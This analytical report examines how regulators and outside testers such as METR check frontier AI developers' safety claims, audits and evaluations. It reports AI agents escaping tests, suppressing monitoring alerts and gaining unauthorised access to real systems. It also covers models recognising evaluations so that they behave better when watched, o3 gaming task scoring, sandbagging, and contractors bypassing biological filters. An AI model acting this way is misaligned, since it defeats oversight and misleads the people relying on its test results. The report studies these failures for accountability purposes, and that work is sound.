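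The section on risks and tests, probably the longest, describes how the developer looked for dangers, how it ran and scored each evaluation, and how the results compare with those of people and other models. The official can check the arithmetic. The official will also notice if a whole risk category is missing, because the Code names four that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the document can't prove that the scores are genuine or that the developer ran each test only once.

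The Code partly solves this by requiring at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which the official can mark independently. If the developer had marked 20% of all answers wrongly, five random samples would include at least one error 67% of the time. If it had marked 5% wrongly, they would include one only 23% of the time, and the official would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an error. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which makes this one of the most useful provisions in the Code. The provision still relies on the developer to draw the samples at random and not to draw again if it dislikes the first five.

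The developer then describes its safeguards and security. The official can learn from this which protections the developer claims to have, but not how well they work. Finally, the developer attaches any available reports from external evaluators or explains why it used none. The official can see whether the evaluators agree with the developer's summary of their work, and could call them to ask what they couldn't test.

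The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore still lack much of the evidence when the public starts using the model.

### High-risk uses have a separate route

The AI Act also regulates AI systems by what people use them for. It classes a system as high-risk if it is used, for example, to screen job applicants, mark exams or assess people's credit, or if it serves as a safety component in certain products. Before selling such a system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, the EU's term for showing that a product meets legal requirements.

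For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider assesses its own compliance. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would test its product, write the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, much as an American carmaker certifies its own cars. The authorities can ask for the documentation but do not have to read it before the product is sold. The provider of a facial recognition system needs an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess the system if the provider has not fully applied the official European standards. AI in a medical device usually goes through the notified body that already examines the device. In both cases the provider needs a certificate from the notified body before it can sell the product, and this is the closest the Act comes to type approval.

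None of these duties applied in December 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because the technical standards were late. The delay is understandable, since a company cannot easily certify that it meets an unfinished standard. As a result, the EU will have years of experience with frontier developers' model reports before the first wave of conformity assessments for recruitment software.

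The route for high-risk systems does not address the wider risks of frontier models. A notified body might examine a medical device that uses a language model and conclude that the device is safe for its purpose, but it would have little reason to check whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

### A standard that the developer can rewrite

A frontier developer can change the thresholds in its own safety framework, whereas a carmaker whose car fails a side-impact test cannot raise the limit on the head injury score. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer can add safeguards, delay the release, or revise the threshold.

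SB 53 makes this somewhat more awkward. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to accept the justification, and the company can publish it after the change takes effect. A company could move a threshold in the first week of March, release a model in the second week and explain the new threshold at the end of the month.

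The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that breaks its own binding framework can face the same $1 million penalty as one that lies. Committing to ten specific tests is therefore riskier than committing to "appropriate testing", which is hard to violate. The Code of Practice limits this problem by prescribing much of what a framework must contain, and the AI Office can object if a framework is too weak. In California, a vague framework that covers all ten subjects is probably legal.

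Anthropic made the most debated change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other companies did. The new version dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

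Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that the science of evaluation often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped.

Critics replied that other companies had always been likely to continue, so a promise that lapses when they do had offered little protection. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time magazine that he saw the case for the change but worried that danger might now rise gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm.

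The critics are right that the change makes Anthropic's other voluntary promises less credible, because it is evidence that the company will revise a commitment once it becomes burdensome. Yet the old pledge may have distorted the safety evidence, since a company that has to pause when it finds a serious danger has a strong reason not to find one. Raising its estimate of misalignment risk in August 2026 did not oblige Anthropic to stop, and it is hard to know whether the company would have been as candid under the old policy.

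Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its standard depend on its competitors. Its framework, as revised in April 2025, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic describes how it meets its duties under SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a commitment that appears only in the policy may not be enforceable under that law.

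### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes four points about internal controls, the authority of the staff who oversee them, outside assessment and review by a board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

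The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each must also announce a plan for technical controls by that date and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

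These commitments leave the most important parts of an audit undefined. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and that nothing determines when the auditor must finish. The commitments also don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. It is unclear whether an outside tester already working inside a developer would count. Monitoring also falls short of an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it, because an audit must end in a stated assurance. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves.

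The accord may still be worth something. Six chief executives have publicly accepted that outsiders should examine their safety work, which SB 53 does not require. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. A public promise can also have unintended legal effects, because a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one might face a claim that it misled its customers. California is already suing OpenAI on a similar theory.

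### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had treated as high-risk for cybersecurity, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had intended the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because OpenAI had written the requirement, it could also explain what the requirement had meant. California does not appear to have acted on the complaint.

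Many more authorities got involved after the Hugging Face hack. In August, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena, and California served its own at the end of September. None of these states needed a frontier AI law to do this, because attorneys general can investigate companies under their general powers.

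California sued on November 16. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law can overlap with SB 53, because a business practice that breaks another law can also count as unfair competition. Still, it is telling that the state put a general consumer law first. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with frameworks, while the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading claims about almost anything and lets a judge order a company to change its practices.

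Much of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that the company repeatedly promised robust monitoring, secure test environments and constant oversight, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the hack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. No court had ruled on these allegations by early December. If they are accurate, the company's statements were no evidence that its safeguards worked.

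The state also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also cited OpenAI's announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Using disclosures this way gives developers an incentive to admit less, so that prosecutors have less to quote. The state tries to counter that incentive by also attacking what OpenAI held back, complaining that the company answered subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

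OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the hack and to stronger safeguards in its research systems. OpenAI is probably right that other labs share the problem, but that does not answer the claim that its earlier assurances were misleading.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times as high. The order to change the company's practices and the demand that it give up profits from them could matter much more than these penalties. A year earlier, the same attorney general had negotiated concessions during OpenAI's restructuring. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization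 Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) that they would ensure the company prioritised safety. The later suit suggests that such a general promise is very hard to supervise.

Private groups are using the same consumer law, although only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, as PolicyRisk notes. On November 12, four advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), which is a much bigger demand than a fine for a misleading document.

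The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for more information about agents that had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was assessing their replies and planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The investigations would be an early test of the fining powers the Commission gained in August.

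The Commission may first have to establish that the law applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the AI Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental versions. The Code calls for signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, which supports a broader reading. If the narrower reading prevails, the AI Office will have detailed reports on the models companies sell but much less authority over stronger models they are still testing. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, but developers write those too, and SB 53 does not require an outside check.

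## What has outside checking of AI developers' evidence found?

An outsider can check a developer's safety evidence by reviewing the argument, repeating the test, or testing the same thing by a different method. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 20% on a biology test and concludes that the model could not help anyone build a weapon. A reviewer of the argument can object that a low score on this test proves little about weapons, but has to assume the score is accurate. A laboratory that repeats the test can find out whether the score was due to chance or came from an older version of the model. But if the questions are bad, the laboratory will get the same misleading score. Watching novices attempt a practical task with and without the model could reveal this, but it costs much more, and the developer can blame any disagreement on the new method.

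Much of the public record of outside checking in frontier AI consists of reviews of the developer's argument. METR has published five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

### A survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that a model able to replace researchers could advance AI or weapons faster than anyone could make them safe. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

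The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this answer could mean anything from 0% to just under 50%. The survey results would have been the same whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents write in a percentage.

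Five of the 16 did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. It did not follow up in the same way with the 11 whose answers implied low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

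Asking only one side to reconsider can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose 30% of people would switch their answer, in either direction, if asked to reconsider. If Anthropic asks only the five people who gave worrying answers, the expected number of such answers falls from 5 to 3.5. If it asks all 16, the expected number rises to 6.8, because some of the other 11 switch too. ChemoCentryx made a much worse version of this mistake in the Tavneos trial, when its staff searched only for errors that had counted against the drug.

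One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one, and that an accurate summary would have said fifteen people were below 50% and one had not answered. METR knew about the missing answer because Anthropic had mentioned it in correspondence, so readers of the published report could not have caught the error.

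METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but that is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their effect. The wording of Anthropic's survey may also have made the answers less reliable, since it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

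METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that a model could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and that this might speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

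METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that without this outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release could not have waited for months of public use, so it would have had to rely on the survey, the company's assurance and perhaps some outside tests. METR's agreement is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but it provides almost no evidence that Anthropic's method would have detected an unsafe model. By the time METR published the review in May, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

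### What METR saw, and what changed

The first of the five reviews, in October 2025, probably changed the most. It examined *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions in writing.

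One assumption was that training had not taught the models to hide bad intentions in their written reasoning, which Anthropic's monitors read. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure to do so was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only read the report would not have discovered this, because it emerged from a narrow question that someone at the company had to check.

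METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to test whether they would give the same ones. By publication it had interviewed only one, who did not substantially contradict the company. One interview is weak evidence for a company of that size. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

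Over about two months, METR's list of problems shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic fixed some problems in the report and answered others privately, while METR added new ones, so the net drop of 11 isn't a count of the problems Anthropic fixed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) was more critical. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests, but METR rated its agreement as "uncertain". METR thought the model might have behaved well partly because it could tell when it was being tested. It also noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

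Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on the tasks than reported. The error did not favor Anthropic, since it had made the model look more dangerous than it was. Still, METR reasonably concluded that other experiments in the report might contain undetected mistakes.

The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the reviewers questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

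| Review | What METR saw beyond the public report | Main disagreement | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Redacted passages, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one interview | Opus 4 might hide bad motives without ever writing them down | Corrected an answer and revised the report |
| March 2026 | Redacted passages, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The model might recognise tests; weak evidence on the limits of its abilities | Prepared a revised report |
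| May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, some internal monitoring results | The survey could not support the conclusion | Was expected to correct the missing answer |
| October 2026 | The internal version of the report | The methodology | Asked for no redactions |
| November 2026 | The private report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Anthropic may already have crossed an early warning threshold | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

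METR agreed with Anthropic all five times that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. This agreement is only limited evidence that the risk was low, because most of METR's information about Anthropic's own tests came from Anthropic. If the company had misreported them, both would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion. A developer determined to mislead the reviewer would have a good chance of succeeding.

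### Just below two

The disagreement in November was about a number that mattered for a threshold in Anthropic's own rules, which concerns AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a developer crosses this threshold when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

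In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was slightly under two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

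The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who reads "not yet" will assume the company was some distance from its threshold, when Anthropic privately thought it might already have crossed the threshold. No outsider could have found this by checking the public report more carefully, because the report left out the uncertainty.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how fast the company was progressing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities had advanced at about twice their earlier rate since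 October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to establish whether the true figure is above 2. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

Anthropic gave METR access to data that few companies would show outsiders, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a good reason, especially if the findings are right. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's, which is still an improvement because METR does not sell models.

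### Running the same test again

When OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. After o3's release the following April, Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, measured about 10%.

OpenAI had not invented its figure, and its December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch's. Epoch used a newer set of problems, the released model differed from the preview, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power for the higher score. These are innocent explanations, but together they mean that customers could not use the system that earned the headline score.

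Meta had a similar problem that month with Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version had come second on a popular ranking in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The version that Meta released came 32nd when the ranking's operators tested it. Both results were real, but they came from different versions. Repeating a test is a good way to catch this kind of substitution, as long as the outsider tests the released version. If the developer supplies the model, the outsider may only confirm the score of the wrong version.

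### The Epic sepsis model

A more serious case arose in medicine before large language models became popular. Epic, the biggest supplier of electronic health records in the United States, sold hospitals a model meant to warn doctors when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although almost nobody outside the company had published a check of its accuracy.

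Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Using 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, they measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63.

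| At the alert setting the hospital used | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays in which the patient had sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Stays in which the model raised an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged | 33% |
| Alerts in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |
| Sepsis cases flagged that doctors had not treated promptly | 183 (7%) |

The last row matters most to a hospital. An alert is useful if doctors learn something new from it, and this happened in 183 cases, while the model raised nearly 7,000 alerts.

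Much of the gap seems to have come from differences in how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had relied partly on billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical definitions. The model also used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, so it sometimes gave a high score to a patient whose doctor already suspected an infection. Anyone who repeated Epic's test with Epic's definitions would probably have found a similar result, but would not have learned whether the model helped patients.

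Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model to their own patients before using it. This was a fair point about using the product, but it did little to defend the figures hospitals had relied on when choosing it. In 2022 the company overhauled the model, adopting a more standard definition of sepsis and relying less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. The same year, the FDA issued guidance indicating that software of this kind can count as a medical device.

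The Michigan study happened without a legal requirement because a hospital had the model, the patient records and researchers who wanted to check how well the model worked. AI developers' customers could run similar studies of ordinary uses of a language model, but no customer has records of how often the model helps someone make a weapon.

### Tests the developer did not design

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. It judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned overall as its own. On one OpenAI test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and made more mistakes.

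A company tends to test for the faults it already worries about. OpenAI's test showed how many questions Claude left unanswered out of caution, and how many wrong answers OpenAI's own, less cautious models gave. The exchange was less useful for measuring danger in absolute terms. The companies had relaxed some safeguards for it, each knew its own models better than the other's, and OpenAI found that its automatic grader had made mistakes in a test of attempts to get around the models' rules.

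Rivals also have conflicting incentives when they inspect each other. Each may go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment, but each gains when the other looks bad. Anthropic's praise for o3 is therefore more convincing than a complaint would have been.

The UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI models, reported on December 1, 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute said the results supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both Astra models for cybersecurity risk.

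The agreement would have been more important if OpenAI had called the models safe. A company has little to gain from exaggerating a danger that commits it to stronger safeguards, although a frightening rating can be good publicity. The institute's test had limits, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so it measured what they can do but not how well OpenAI stops customers from using them that way.

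Outsiders can also test a safeguard by attacking it. According to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. In October, people from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's equivalent. Anthropic's risk reports rely heavily on this kind of monitoring, and both exercises found new vulnerabilities that a review of the written argument would probably have missed.

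### Faults found from inside

Some of the most serious known faults became known without any outside test. Anthropic uses filters to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

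According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's risk report, about 50,000 people had this access, and they had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had hired them, many with weak screening. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers had no logs to review.

Afterwards, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were trying to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

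This is somewhat reassuring, but reading 30 of the 378 transcripts and finding them all clean is still compatible with about 9% of that group being worrying. The bigger uncertainty is how much Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and reading only the transcripts it flagged cannot reveal that.

Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The report said the risk from the company's models was "very low", but the company now says it was "low" at that time. METR's May review of the report would not have caught the gap, because it covered only the section on automated research, not the two on chemical and biological weapons. An outsider who tested the filters on Anthropic's public products would probably have found them working normally. To find the gap, someone had to have a list of every route to the models and check whether the filters ran on each one.

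In April, a tip from outside Anthropic revealed a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to Anthropic's models, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic blocked this access the same day. It also said, rightly, that discovering the filter gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

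Preparing for an outside inspection can itself turn up faults. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling files for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

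The fourth case turned up before METR had examined anything. A company that knows an outsider will inspect its files has a reason to check them more carefully first, so counting only the faults that inspectors report understates what inspections achieve.

### When the outsider makes the same mistake

Many AI models can distinguish tests from real use at least some of the time, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On the measure used for the sepsis model, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

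Suppose, with invented figures, that a model does something harmful in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of the developer's tests and does nothing harmful in those. The developer will measure a rate of 0.4%. An independent laboratory that repeats the tests will also measure 0.4%, so the regulator will have two results that are both a fifth of the true rate, even though both testers reported honestly. If another tester builds its scenarios from records of real use and the model recognises only 20% of them, that tester will measure 1.6%, and the disagreement will give the regulator a reason to doubt the lower figure.

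In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test made it less likely to misbehave. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model recognising that it was being tested, and the researchers could not say how much.

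The same doubt applies to a more recent result. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, the institute replayed the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person had not lowered the rate of attack either.

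Testers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. METR warned in its October 2025 review that this may not be enough, because a model could learn during training to recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and nobody appears to have a reliable way to rule this out.

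Models can also game the scoring. In 2025, METR found that o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring or the task in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research problems, for example by producing a fast result without doing the work. On another set of tasks, it did so in fewer than 1% of runs. If the scoring program counts such runs as successes, the developer's score will be too high, and so will the score of any laboratory that reruns the same program.

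This is easier to deal with than evaluation awareness, because a person who reads the transcripts can often see what happened. But reading takes time, and a tester with a few days before a release may have thousands of transcripts. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, and published the evaluations in June and September 2026, respectively. Testers working before a release need enough time to read a sample of the transcripts as well as count the scores.

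Outsiders may also share a supplier with the developer. All four incidents that Anthropic investigated happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Another developer or a government that bought the same tests could easily have run them with the same error.

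## What access do outside testers need?

The access a tester needs depends on the claim. A developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. That could be true because the model lacks the capability, or because safeguards block help it could otherwise give. An outsider can test the safeguards with an ordinary account and some persistence. Testing the capability requires a version without safeguards, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have given the answer. If the developer also claims that none of its staff can use that version unnoticed, the tester needs access to the company's records.

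### Queries, internals and records

Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read the answers. White-box access also lets the tester see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity as it works. Gray-box access gives a partial view, such as the raw written reasoning that customers usually see only in summary, or samples of the internal activity without a copy of the weights.

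| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The public model refuses a set of questions about a dangerous virus | The model does not know the answers |
| Gray-box | The model's reasoning during a test contained no plan to cheat | No further training would bring out a dangerous ability |
| White-box | A modest amount of further training does not bring out that ability | Staff always run the model with its monitor switched on |
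| Documents | The safety case covers every threat in the developer's framework | Staff follow the written procedures |
| Logs | The filters ran on all of last month's recorded traffic | Nothing went wrong where logging was off |
| Interviews with staff | The people who ran the tests agree with the published conclusion | The model cannot design a toxin |

Anthropic's unlogged contractor platforms are an example of the problem with logs.

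To check some claims, a tester has to change the model. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. A thief with stolen weights might do this to stop the model from refusing requests. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned one to be as dangerous in biology and cybersecurity as the company could make it. According to METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed the method and made recommendations.

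Fine-tuning can also expose a model that does badly on purpose. Suppose a model scores 20% on a biology test, then 70% after training on a few dozen correct answers to other questions. That few examples could hardly have taught it the subject, so the model probably had much of the knowledge already. A score that stays at 20% is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because the training may have failed to draw it out.

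White-box access lets testers study evaluation awareness. They can look for the internal activity that appears when a model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model behaved somewhat worse. If a model still behaves well, that is only moderately reassuring, because the testers may not have suppressed the right activity.

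### Is it the model that customers use?

Results for one version of a model may not apply to the version on sale, as the Llama 4 and o3 cases showed. A tester can compare the two by asking both the same questions many times. If the tested version answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time and the version on sale does so 40% of the time, a tester needs about 390 answers from each to detect the difference four times out of five. This takes little compute, but a match on ordinary questions doesn't rule out a difference on rare, dangerous ones.

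A digital fingerprint of the weights is stronger evidence. The tester records it during the test, and the developer's hardware would later have to prove that it is running weights with the same fingerprint. But a model can become more dangerous without a change to its weights. Brundage and colleagues list other factors, including filters, hidden instructions, the tools a model can use and the rules for choosing which model handles a request. They call changes in these "configuration drift" and want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

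They also warn against examining only a developer's best-behaved product. A company may have dozens of models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers, and an accurate report on the flagship can mislead readers about the rest.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it justifies. The cost estimates are very uncertain. The last column gives Brundage and colleagues' view as of January 2026.

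| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; raw reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
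| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access; samples of logs; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
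| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several audit teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

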